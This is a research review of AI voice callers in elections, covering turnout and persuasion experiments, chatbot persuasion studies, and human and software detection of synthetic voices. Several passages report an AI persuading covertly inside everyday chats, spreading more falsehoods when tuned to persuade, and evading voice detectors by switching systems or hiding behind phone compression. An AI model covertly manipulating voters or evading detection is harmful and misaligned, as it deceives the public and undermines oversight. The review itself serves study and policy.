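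Paid callers can raise turnout when they don't rush the conversation. In the 2002 congressional elections, David Nickerson evaluated a campaign that paid a phone bank top rates to call young voters in a chatty, unhurried manner, with pauses for questions. Calls in the last week raised turnout by 5 points among the people they reached, while calls in the three weeks before that had no apparent effect. Nickerson's *Quality Is Job One* (2007) reports that volunteers in the same experiment, which had more than 100,000 subjects, were ineffective. Earlier work had found volunteers more effective than paid callers. Nickerson's *Volunteer Phone Calls Can Increase Turnout*, for example, reports that eight volunteer campaigns raised turnout by 3.8 points.

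Ha and Karlan (2008), in *Get-Out-the-Vote Phone Calls*, had a single phone bank use three scripts in North Carolina and Missouri before the 2004 election. The standard script, with one exchange between caller and voter, raised turnout by 1.0 percentage point among those reached. A script with two exchanges raised it by 3.3 points, or 2.3 after the researchers adjusted for voting history and other traits. A third script, which had three exchanges and also asked people to mobilise their neighbours, raised it by only 1.3 points, so more conversation did not always raise turnout more. Ha and Karlan suspect that the extra request blurred the message.

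The other experiment, by Christopher Mann and Casey Klofstad in 2010, kept the script the same and varied the phone bank. Each of four firms called more than 100,000 voters. Two that specialised in political or fundraising calls raised turnout by 0.9 and 1.4 points among the people they spoke with, while the two general-purpose firms raised it by 0.2 points. The difference presumably came from how the callers delivered the script.

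These results are somewhat encouraging for AI callers. A voice agent can keep an unhurried pace and leave the same pause for questions on its thousandth call as on its first. But its delivery may be poor in other ways, such as interrupting people or keeping them waiting. Voters may also respond to a friendly call partly because another person took the trouble to make it, and the experiments with human callers can't separate that effect from the effect of the caller's manner.

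### What happens when few people answer

In *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*, Mann and Haenschen combined the results of many such experiments. They separated even-year general elections, which attract a lot of attention, from quieter contests such as primaries and local elections. The table gives their estimates of the effect on turnout, in percentage points.

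| Type of call | Quieter elections | Even-year general elections |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer, effect on people reached | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Paid caller, effect on people reached | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Recorded message, effect on everyone called | 0.6 | Too few experiments |

The estimate for recordings comes from only five experiments, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.1. Many of the experiments with human callers are old, and people have since become much harder to reach. Mann and Haenschen note that the contact rate of professional phone centres fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018. Organisers of volunteer phone banks now expect a contact rate of 10 to 12%.

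A good conversation raises turnout far more than a recording does among the people who have one, but at a contact rate of 11%, most people on the list never do. Volunteers in a general election would therefore produce about 2.5 extra votes per 1,000 people on their list. That is roughly what Kling and Stratmann found for recordings in 2014, and what Mann and Haenschen estimate for text messages to strangers.

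AI callers would also be unable to persuade people who don't answer the phone, but they could redial or call a longer list more cheaply. An AI caller half as effective as a volunteer could produce as many votes by dialling twice as many people, provided the campaign could lawfully call them and they did not tire of the calls.

### Changing someone's vote

The largest test here of whether a call can change a voter's mind, rather than get a supporter to the polls, comes from Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign. *Persuasion and Persistence* (Nickerson, 2025) describes how the campaign matched similar voters in pairs across 19 states and randomly chose one voter in each pair to call. In January and February, volunteers tried 345,481 landline numbers and completed 54,649 calls.

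The volunteers first asked whom the voter supported. If the voter firmly supported Mitt Romney, the eventual Republican nominee, they were to end the conversation politely. They were to give anyone less certain a few talking points about the economy and the middle class. Two to five days later, a survey firm that didn't know about the experiment phoned both members of the pair.

Among people who named a candidate, 48.1% of the group assigned to calls chose Obama, compared with 46.0% of the others. Only 38% of the first group had actually spoken with a volunteer, so Nickerson estimates that a completed call raised Obama's share by about 5 points, with a margin of error from roughly 1 to 9 points. Most of the change came from people moving away from Romney. Nickerson finds this notable because, he writes, the script never mentioned the Republicans. But the sample script in his appendix criticises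 "our opponents" for wanting tax cuts for those at the top, which may help explain the shift.

The duration of the effect is much less certain. A second survey, six to ten weeks after the calls, again found a 5-point effect, and Nickerson concludes that about 80% of the original effect remained. But only 2,575 people answered, and the margin of error was more than 8 points either way, so the true effect by then could have been zero. A third survey, at least 12 weeks after the calls, found no effect. The election was still five months away. Nickerson accepts that these voters may have returned to their usual party by November. He cites Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's 2018 review of 49 field experiments, whose title refers to the "minimal persuasive effects" of campaign contact in general elections.

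Calls made closer to an election have not clearly worked better. *An Experimental Field Study of the GOTV and Persuasion Effects* (2005) found that partisan calls in a 2002 primary for governor had no significant effect on turnout or vote choice.

Longer conversations may be more persuasive. In July 2020, the progressive group People's Action tried "deep canvassing" by phone, in which the caller listens at length and exchanges personal experiences with the voter instead of reciting talking points. Broockman and Kalla estimated that 695 such conversations increased Joe Biden's margin by 3.1 points among the people who had them. The researchers had no randomly chosen comparison group, because the canvassers tried to call everyone who had answered two earlier surveys, so they compared how opinions changed over time. If people willing to have a long talk with a stranger were already moving towards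 Biden, the estimate is too high.

### 4,300 phone calls with an AI

Researchers at Brigham Young University ran what appears to be the largest experiment on political persuasion by AI over the phone. They had 4,300 people talk with lifelike AI agents, which tried to change each person's view on an assigned political topic. The researchers gave all the agents the same prompt and randomly assigned each person a male or female voice.

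The experiment was about gender. In *Gender, Political Persuasion, and Generative AI*, a conference paper on the study, Preece explains that men and women usually differ in both how they argue and how they sound, so researchers who compare human speakers can't easily tell which difference matters. With an AI agent, they can change the voice and keep the instructions the same. This control is good but imperfect, because the agent responds to what people say, and its arguments would have changed if people spoke differently to a female voice.

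Overall, the male and female voices were equally persuasive. But *The Sound of Persuasion*, the university's summary, reports that only the female voices lost influence when they took positions that clashed with gender stereotypes. People apparently applied their expectations of men and women to software. A campaign could exploit this by choosing a different voice for each issue, which is much harder to do with volunteers.

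The published abstract does not report how much the calls changed people's opinions overall, which is the figure campaigns would most want. The two voices had equal results, but this could mean that both persuaded many people or that both persuaded hardly anyone. The abstract also doesn't mention a comparison with human callers or a later check on whether any change lasted.

The participants had also agreed to take part. They answered the call and listened to the end, which few people on a voter list would do. Research on typed chat suggests this difference could matter. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found a large effect from one assigned conversation but little effect from persuasion worked into people's everyday chats.

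OpenAI has compared spoken AI with human speakers, though not by phone. Its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports a test on more than 3,800 people in states without a close Senate race. Conversations with the AI shifted opinions 65% as much as conversations with a human, and AI recordings shifted them 78% as much as human recordings. A week later, the effects of both the AI conversations and the AI recordings were close to zero. Voice models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the gap with humans may have narrowed or closed. That wouldn't necessarily make the effects last longer, since even the volunteers' calls for Obama had no detectable effect after three months.

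### The missing trial

There appears to be no published randomised trial of AI calls to voters who had not signed up for a study. Any campaign with an AI caller and a voter list could run one, as far as the consent rule allows.

The low contact rate is the main obstacle to measuring these effects. Suppose one person in ten talked with an AI agent, and the call raised turnout among those people by 2 percentage points. Turnout across the whole list would rise by 0.2 points, and researchers would need about a million people in each group to detect that reliably.

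The blood-donation calls in West Haven suggest a cheaper design. The agent could phone everyone and, once a person answered, be randomly assigned to talk about either voting or something unrelated. Researchers would compare only the people who talked with the agent, and about 10,000 conversations of each kind would be enough. At the 75 cents a call that the NIH health survey paid, those 20,000 conversations would cost about $15,000. Adding human callers with the same instructions would show how much it matters that the caller is a machine.

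Someone may already have run such an experiment privately. Mann and Haenschen point out that political groups often keep their experiments secret because they don't want rivals to copy what works or anyone to notice what failed.

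## What experiments on AI chat show, and how far they carry over to calls

Since no published trial has measured how AI calls affect ordinary voters, the best evidence on AI persuasion comes from experiments with typed chat. Several had thousands of participants, and most found that an AI can change political opinions in about ten minutes. But nearly all of them measured what happens after someone has agreed to talk, and phone campaigns most often fail to get that agreement.

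### How far one chat moves people

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested how well chatbots could persuade voters in three national elections. Each participant chatted with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Before and after the chat, participants rated their preference between the two on a scale from 0 to 100 and said how they would vote if the election were that day. The table shows the difference after the chats between participants who talked to opposing chatbots.

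| Election | Participants | Gap on the preference scale | Gap in stated votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 points | 3.1 points for Harris, 2.2 for Trump |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 points | 8.4 points for Carney, 9.8 for Poilievre |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 points | 9.5 points for Trzaskowski, 6.3 for Nawrocki |

When the researchers told the AI to avoid facts and evidence, the gap in preference shrank to about 4 points in Canada and 2 in Poland.

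All these gaps overstate what one campaign could gain, because they combine the effects of two rival chatbots. The pro-Harris chatbot raised Harris's share of stated votes by 2.1 points from before the chat, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's by 1.4. These are still large effects for a presidential race. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one point.

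Lin and colleagues also tested chatbots on a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, with about 500 people. Among those without a strong opinion, people who talked to the "yes" chatbot ended up 23 points apart from those who talked to the "no" chatbot. An AI caller would probably have more effect on an obscure measure than in a presidential race, because presumably most Americans had made up their minds about Trump and few had thought much about legalising psychedelics.

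Opinions on policy also moved further in the largest of the chat studies than votes for president did in other studies. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models, for nine minutes on average. The leading commercial models raised agreement with a policy statement by roughly 9 to 12 points out of 100.

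The effects measured in surveys like these would presumably be much smaller in a real campaign. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with a video of 30 to 60 seconds in which a person argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. The chatbots increased support for the policy by 20 points, and the video increased it by 14. Real advertising, however, moves votes by less than a point. Part of the difference is that policy opinions are easier to change than votes. The rest probably comes from paying people to watch and then asking them straight away.

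### Whether answering back helps

An AI voice agent is worth its extra cost over a robocall only if replying to people makes a difference. In the study of 707 issues, Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by having some participants read a 200-word message from the AI instead of chatting with it. Conversation moved opinions 2.9 points (41%) more than the message with GPT-4o, and 3.6 points (52%) more with GPT-4.5, so the message alone must have moved them about 7 points.

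Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no such advantage. In May 2024 they ran two survey experiments, with 1,862 Americans on immigration and 1,819 on teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each person's opinion in one of four ways:

- a general message
- a message tailored to the person's traits and beliefs
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued its case
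- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it drew out the person's own reasons for changing their mind.

Most effects were between 2.5 and 4 points. Neither tailoring nor conversation clearly beat the general message, and the motivational interview was often the weakest of the four.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points. A gain of 41% to 52% on a message with an effect of 2.5 to 4 points is only 1 to 2 points, so they could easily have missed it. But their results showed no trend in favour of conversation, and the single messages sometimes did better.

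Argyle and colleagues also used an older model, two of the most divisive topics in American politics, and chats that lasted a few minutes at most, and these differences may matter too. The AI's instructions also matter, but their effect varies by model. Chen and colleagues told the AI to provide information, the instruction that had worked best in the British study. This made little difference overall, but it cut the effect of GPT-4.1 from 17 points to 13. A campaign therefore can't assume that a script that worked with one model will work with another.

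Findings on tailoring are more consistent. In the British study, giving the AI information about the person added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. Ashley's use of voter profiles probably added little if it only changed how the arguments were worded. These experiments don't rule out a larger effect from choosing a subject the voter cares about.

The 200-word message is roughly the written equivalent of a robocall. It moved opinions by 7 points in a survey, whereas Governor Perry's recorded endorsement had no detectable effect on voters in Texas. An endorsement isn't a policy argument, but the difference in results is another reason to expect much smaller effects outside a survey.

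### Why AI beat the debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 participants, who were not told whether they were talking to a human. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and the best could win £1,000. The AI raised agreement with a policy by about 13 points, compared with 8 for the debaters and 7 for the canvassers.

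Much of the AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it only tied with debaters who had had eight hours of coaching.

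This is probably the most useful chat result for predicting phone calls, because speech imposes a similar limit. At 150 words a minute, the unrestricted AI would need almost 13 minutes to read out its side of a typical chat. The restricted AI would need a little over two minutes, which fits into an ordinary call. The restriction reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points, or about 30%, but it still moved opinions by nearly 10 points. Having less room for facts would therefore make an AI caller less persuasive, but not useless.

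An AI caller might have no advantage over a human one, because people speak much faster than they type. A debater who takes 95 seconds to type 54 words can say them in about 22 seconds. People also did better than AI in OpenAI's 2024 test of spoken conversations, though that test used an older voice model.

The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. By the researchers' figures, the coached debaters made four or five claims per conversation, yet they matched an AI that made 12. They may have chosen better arguments, or each extra claim may add less than the one before.

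The accuracy of claims seems to matter less than their quantity. Participants were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false. In the earlier British study, the methods that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. A campaign that adjusts its AI caller only to win people over may therefore also make it tell more falsehoods.

### Changing minds and getting people to act

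Campaigns often want to get supporters to vote or give money, which is simpler than changing minds. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI chat could get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, using 14,779 British adults. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. A chat averaging seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

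The chats that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Effects on opinions and on signing were not significantly correlated across the 15 combinations of model and chat type in the first experiment, or across the eight strategies in the second. With so few data points, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. Providing information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of the eight strategies at getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the techniques.

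The AI changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already had. A campaign would therefore need one script for undecided voters and another for getting supporters to the polls. Getting supporters to vote would still be harder than getting them to sign, because signing took a minute and came straight after the chat, whereas voters have to act days after the call.

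In the study with the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a test of AI fundraising. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Chatting with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and chatting with a canvasser raised it by 7 pence. However, the canvassers had to type, and people may give away money a researcher has just given them more readily than their own.

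### How much is left by election day

In Lin and colleagues' US experiment, about a third of the change in preference remained more than a month later. The researchers estimated this by comparing each person's shift right after the chat with their shift at the follow-up. If the 16% who missed the follow-up had all returned to their old views, the figure would be a quarter.

A direct comparison of the two groups at the follow-up is less reassuring, because the remaining gap in candidate preference was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The gap in stated votes for Harris was 3.0 points, almost as large as at the start, but the gap for Trump had disappeared. These results are too inconsistent to show precisely how fast the effect faded.

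The British studies give clearer evidence of how long the effects last. In the study of 707 issues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the contest with the debaters, the researchers surveyed people again after 5 to 10 months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

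A third is therefore a reasonable guess for a conversation a month before an election, but too high for one in spring. It may be too high even a month out, since a real opponent would use that time to argue back.

### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

The experiment closest to everyday use found by far the smallest effect. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), researchers built a chatbot and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Fewer than one in a thousand enrolled (4,423 people), and the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. In one group, the chatbot argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, when the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them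 had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. If the question had been a ballot proposal for $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have moved about 21 votes in 100. The hidden arguments would have moved about 1 in 100, which could be chance.

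One reason is that the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw it mentioned. This explains only part of the gap, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations among people who did receive the arguments. A passing remark is also weaker than a proper discussion, and the parts of a conversation that mentioned basic income typically came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open chat. People also noticed, rating the chatbot as more biased and being less willing to recommend it.

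The result shows that a strong effect in one assigned conversation reveals little about a population in which few people have that conversation. It does not show that AI calls would fail, because a canvassing call is more like the open conversation, with the caller naming the candidate and getting to the point.

### What changes on the phone

Nearly all the chat participants had volunteered for paid studies. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, they even knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). A voter who answers a campaign call has not agreed to take part in anything. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that most research on AI persuasion relies on "enforced exposure", and their own surveys found that people dislike AI outreach.

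Hanging up is also easier than leaving a paid survey. In the study of 707 issues, participants could stop after two turns without losing their fee, yet they stayed for seven on average. This suggests people find political chats with AI interesting once they start. But the sample already excluded people who don't care for surveys, and many of Ashley's listeners gave only one-word answers. A campaign may record a call as a conversation even if the voter said "yes" twice and hung up after hearing almost none of the argument.

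People on a call have no text to reread, so complicated arguments and figures should be less effective than in a chat. This might also help the caller, because listeners have less chance to find fault with a claim. Nobody seems to have tested which effect is larger by giving people the same AI conversation in speech and in writing.

A warm voice might build trust that text can't, but a three-second silence or a misheard name could destroy it. Hackenburg and colleagues mention research that found only a small advantage for video over text in political messages, so any advantage of voice over text may also be small. *The Sound of Persuasion*, the phone experiment with 4,300 people, compared male and female voices but did not compare speech with text.

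### From 100,000 calls to 100 votes

To see what these results might mean for a campaign, suppose an AI caller dials 100,000 numbers and 10% of the people have a real conversation with it. If each conversation raises the chance of voting for the candidate by 3 percentage points, and a third of that effect lasts until election day, the campaign would gain about 100 votes.

100,000 × 0.10 × 0.03 × ⅓ = 100 votes

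If all those votes came from the main opponent, the margin would change by 200. If some of the people persuaded didn't vote, the gain would be smaller. At the NIH survey's 75 cents a conversation, each vote would cost $75, compared with about $17 for the partisan recordings of 2014. The AI would have to become much cheaper or more persuasive to match that.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

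| Changed assumption | Votes |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 6% converse, the contact rate of professional phone centres in 2018 | 60 |
| 12% converse, the upper end for volunteer phone banks | 120 |
| The shift is half a point, in line with real advertising | 17 |
| The shift is 1.4 points, as with the pro-Trump chatbot | 47 |
| The shift is 7.2 points, as with Canada's pro-Poilievre chatbot | 240 |
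| 14% of the shift lasts, as in the British study after 5 to 10 months | 42 |
| 42% of the shift lasts, the highest British figure after a month | 126 |

The biggest loss comes at the first step, where 90,000 of the 100,000 numbers dialled don't lead to a conversation. But a campaign can take an evening to measure the share of people who converse, and can make up for the loss by dialling more people, if it has their consent. The forecast depends most on the size of the shift, because its plausible values in the table differ by a factor of 14, compared with 2 for the share who converse and 3 for how much of the shift lasts. The size of the shift is also much harder for a campaign to measure.

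The 100,000 calls would win about 4 votes if all three assumptions took their lowest values in the table, and about 360 if they took their highest. The lower half of that range seems more likely for a well-known candidate in a general election. The 3-point shift is a generous estimate because it is the gap between two opposing chatbots in a paid study. Obama's volunteers produced a larger shift at first, but it seems to have faded within months.

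Points from an opinion scale don't work in this formula because they don't measure changes in votes. The formula would turn the 13 points by which AI moved people in the contest with the debaters into 433 votes, but those points measure agreement with British policies. Even on a 0 to 100 scale of candidate preference, a hundred firm supporters could each move from 80 to 83, raising the average by 3 points without changing any votes. Points can also understate the change in votes. In the eight-week experiment, the open conversation moved people by only 12% of the length of the opinion scale but changed 21% of the mock votes, because many people had been close to the middle.

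## Whether listeners, software and regulators can detect an AI voice

In recent experiments, many people could not hear that a voice was AI-generated, and some who recognised most of the AI voices also mistook most of the real people for machines. Laws that make AI callers identify themselves would matter less if listeners could reliably tell the difference.

### Sixteen scam calls

In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues played 22 Americans the first 10 to 15 seconds of 16 scam calls. Two synthetic voices and two men read the same four scripts, about banking, tax, a lottery and a prize, once calmly and once urgently. Participants could answer "AI", "human" or "unsure". They were right 37.5% of the time, well below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

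Part of the shortfall arises because the researchers counted "unsure" as a wrong answer. Someone who said "unsure" a quarter of the time and otherwise tossed a coin would also score 37.5%. The results for individual clips imply that between 42% and 47% of the definite answers were right. With only four voices, one or two misleading ones could explain why this is still below half. A separate measure, which distinguishes skill from a general leaning towards one answer, put the participants' skill near zero, so they were probably close to guessing.

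Many participants took an "um", a pause or a breath as a sign of a human speaker, but the researchers had written the same hesitations into the scripts for both kinds of voice. Participants also suspected voices that sounded too smooth or too flat, which led them to mistake real men for AI. The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight AI clips and "AI" for five of the eight human clips. People who had taken part in cybersecurity awareness programmes got 6.4 clips right on average, compared with 6.0 for the whole group.

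### Clones and spliced recordings

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024), Barrington and colleagues tested whether listeners could tell a cloned voice from the real speaker's and, separately, whether they could tell if a voice was AI-generated. The study used more than 200 speakers and cloning software from ElevenLabs, the company whose program produced the fake Biden call. Participants who compared a clone with the real speaker judged the two to be the same person about 80% of the time, according to Sun and colleagues. They correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated about 60% of the time.

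The 80% figure is the more relevant one for a call in a politician's voice. A voter who picks up the phone is more likely to wonder who is speaking than whether software made the sound. Knowing the speaker may not help much either. In one experiment, listeners correctly recognised a clone of a professor they knew in only 37% of cases, according to Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*

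Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 Americans to mark the parts of recordings that sounded artificial. The participants left 96.4% of the authentic speech unmarked but marked only 8.3% of the speech in fully synthetic clips.

The 8.3% figure understates how well participants detected synthetic speech, because the researchers scored each fifth of a second separately. Someone who flagged a synthetic clip once got almost no credit for noticing it. Participants flagged synthetic speech more than twice as often as authentic speech and rated it as more mechanical, so they evidently heard some difference, even though they seldom flagged it.

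Listeners did better when a clip mixed real and synthetic speech, marking 29.3% of the synthetic parts, probably because they could compare those parts with the real speech. An AI caller uses a synthetic voice throughout, so listeners can't make that comparison.

### Why the results differ so much

Gohsen and colleagues reviewed 12 listening studies and found that listeners' accuracy at detecting synthetic speech ranged from 16% to 80%. The 16% came from recordings that mixed real and synthetic speech, for which participants had a third option, "partially fake". It therefore isn't comparable with scores from a simple choice between real and fake.

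The voice software can also change listeners' average accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. Synthetic voices were easier to spot when they read complicated sentences such as tongue twisters. Training helped in some studies, and one found that native speakers did better than non-native speakers. A short call with simple sentences and a recent commercial voice would therefore be among the harder ones to detect.

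People often answer the phone while doing something else. Gohsen and colleagues tested the effect of distraction by having 30 people judge cloned newsreader voices while doing a simple memory task. The task did not generally make them less accurate, though someone cooking dinner may be more distracted than a laboratory participant.

In the largest study, people's ability to recognize AI voices varied with the software used. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online listening game with 138 voice systems. Players correctly identified 61.3% of clips from commercial services, compared with about 75% from one older type of system. Their accuracy rose from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% after the fifteenth, but the game gave them the right answer after every clip, which doesn't happen after a phone call.

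### Hits and false alarms

A listener who labeled every voice as AI would identify all the AI voices correctly without having any skill. To measure skill, researchers need both the hit rate (the share of AI voices that people label as AI) and the false-alarm rate (the share of human voices that they label as AI). People can tell the voices apart only to the extent that the hit rate is higher than the false-alarm rate.

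In the 4,100-person scam experiment, participants identified 70.3% of the AI voices as AI. But they correctly identified human callers only 24.3% to 45.8% of the time, according to the researchers' summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*. If all their other answers were "AI", they mistook human callers for AI 54.2% to 75.7% of the time, and at the upper end they suspected human callers more often than AI ones.

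The table compares this result with two other studies. One is the online game, which Müller and Choong compare with a version Müller ran with other colleagues in 2021. The other is a Queen Mary University of London experiment with 80 voice samples, described in the university's *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices*. The experiment's figures come from PYMNTS's *Scientists Say AI Voices Now Match Humans*.

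| Study | Hits | False alarms | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online game, 2021 | 72.9% | 27.3% | 46 |
| Online game, 2026 | 71.2% | 35.9% | 35 |
| Queen Mary, cloned voices | 42% | 38% | 4 |
| Scam experiment | 70.3% | 54.2% to 75.7% | −5 to 16 |

The scam experiment and the 2026 game had almost the same hit rate, but the game's players were far better at telling AI voices from human ones. If half the callers in the scam experiment had been human, participants would have been right only 47% to 58% of the time. Players of the game could replay a clip as often as they liked, and nobody was trying to cheat them. In the scam experiment, the callers' requests probably made participants suspicious, which may have led some of them to call the voice AI.

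The summary of the scam experiment also gives lower figures for detecting AI voices. People who never used AI detected 54.4% of them, and frequent users detected 51.2%. For voice assistants, the figures were 53.9% for people who never used them and 46.1% for frequent users. These results are hard to reconcile with an average of 70.3%, unless moderate users did much better. The lower figures may include written transcripts, for which accuracy was 53.0%, or human voices. In any case, experience with AI gave people no clear advantage.

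Müller and Choong conclude from the two games that people have become more suspicious of real speech, but no worse at hearing the flaws in fakes. The rise in false alarms fits the first claim, but the second is doubtful. Greater suspicion alone would also have led people to catch more fakes. They did not, so the fakes had probably become harder to detect as well. The comparison is also imperfect because some of the real recordings came from newer collections.

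If voters more often suspect that callers are AI, campaigns that use volunteers could be hurt. A volunteer who reads a script in a flat voice may sound like a machine, and voters who dislike AI callers may hang up.

All these experiments used recordings, which lack the long silences and strange answers that can reveal a voice agent on a live call. But a live call may last only a few seconds, and the person who answers has not been asked to judge whether the voice is human.

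### What detection software looks for

Detection software can use differences that people don't consciously notice. Sun and colleagues explain that voice generators tend to produce average-sounding speech and may miss the peculiarities that come from the shape of one person's throat and mouth. The generators may also switch accents on rare words. Other clues include the timing of breaths and the burst of air in a "p" or "t".

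Many detectors learn such differences from examples. The detector that competed with players in the online game used one neural network to turn the sound into numerical features and another to calculate how likely the voice was to be synthetic. Users set the threshold above which a detector raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also wrongly flags more real voices.

Researchers often summarise this trade-off with the equal error rate. They set the threshold so that the share of fakes the detector misses equals the share of real voices it wrongly flags. A detector with an equal error rate of 10% misses 10% of fakes and flags 10% of real speech.

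The detector in the game was right 94.5% of the time, far more often than the players. Its accuracy was only 83.7% on voices from systems that generate speech the way a language model generates text. Müller and Choong warn that detectors often fail on voice systems they were not trained on. Someone who wants to avoid detection can therefore switch to a newer system.

García Martínez-Echevarría, Palacios Hielscher and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Generalization Gap* whether detectors protect people against modern scam calls, and see detection as one part of a broader defence. A detector's score, like a listener's, can mislead, because software that labels most speech fake will catch most fakes even if it cannot tell them from real speech.

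### What the phone line removes

Phone calls discard much of the detail that detectors rely on. A traditional call carries only sounds between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, and newer 4G and 5G calls carry roughly 50 to 7,000 hertz. A codec, the program that compresses the sound for transmission, removes more detail. The words remain easy to understand, but traces of the voice generator may disappear.

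Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, trained a simple detector on clean recordings, using 36 measurements of the voice. Its equal error rate was 9.5% on similar recordings, but 23.5% on speech that had gone through various codecs. A second detector used only four measurements of the first formant, the lowest resonance of a speaker's vocal tract. Its error rate rose less, from 17.0% to 22.9%, mainly because it started higher. On compressed speech the two were about equally accurate, and neither would be reliable enough to justify accusing a caller of using an AI voice.

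Better detectors also become less accurate when audio is heavily compressed. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports a baseline detector with an error rate of 0.34% on a standard test collection. Compressing the clips to 12 kilobits a second, close to the rate of many mobile calls, raised the error rate to 7.97%. On a more varied collection, the rate rose from 8.28% to 25.13%. Compression to 96 kilobits a second made almost no difference.

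Training a detector on compressed speech can help, but if many of the fake examples carry traces of a codec, the detector may learn to treat those traces as the sign of a fake. It could then flag a real person because of a poor phone connection. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, found that some codecs mainly caused real speech to be mistaken for fake, while another mainly caused fakes to be missed. They also redesigned a codec to preserve the clues that detectors need, which greatly reduced errors at very low bit rates. Phone companies would have to adopt such a codec before it could help with calls.

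No independent comparison of commercial detectors on phone-quality sound is available yet. Podonos, which runs a public benchmark for detectors, has prepared two phone versions of its 4,524 test clips, one for traditional calls and one for 4G and 5G. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), which promotes a commercial detector, acknowledges that no results for these versions have appeared. The detector's top ranking is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work on a robocall.

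Software can also test how the caller behaves. Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues (2026), in *Robocalls*, describe RoboHalt, an assistant that answers the phone, talks with the caller and decides whether it is a person. RoboHalt was right 88.7% of the time across several kinds of robocall. The method will probably work less well on AI voice agents, which, unlike recordings, can respond sensibly to questions.

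### When one call in a hundred is AI

Even a good detector can give mostly false alerts if AI calls are rare. Suppose a phone company handles a million calls, of which 1% use an AI voice, and its detector catches 90% of the AI calls and wrongly flags 5% of the human ones. It would flag 9,000 AI calls and 49,500 human calls, so about 85% of its alerts would be false.

- Of the 10,000 AI calls, the detector flags 9,000.
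- Of the 990,000 human calls, it flags 49,500.
- Of the 58,500 alerts, 9,000 are right, or about 15%.

The next table changes these assumptions. Its fourth row uses the 23.5% equal error rate that Sukhdeve and colleagues found on compressed speech.

| AI share of calls | AI calls caught | Human calls wrongly flagged | Alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 58,500 | 15% |
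| 1% | 99% | 5% | 59,400 | 17% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.5% | 13,950 | 65% |
| 1% | 76.5% | 23.5% | 240,300 | 3% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 135,000 | 67% |

Catching nearly every AI call barely increases the share of alerts that are correct, while cutting false alarms by 90% makes most alerts correct. A phone company that wants to warn its customers should therefore set a high threshold for flagging calls, even if it misses more AI calls.

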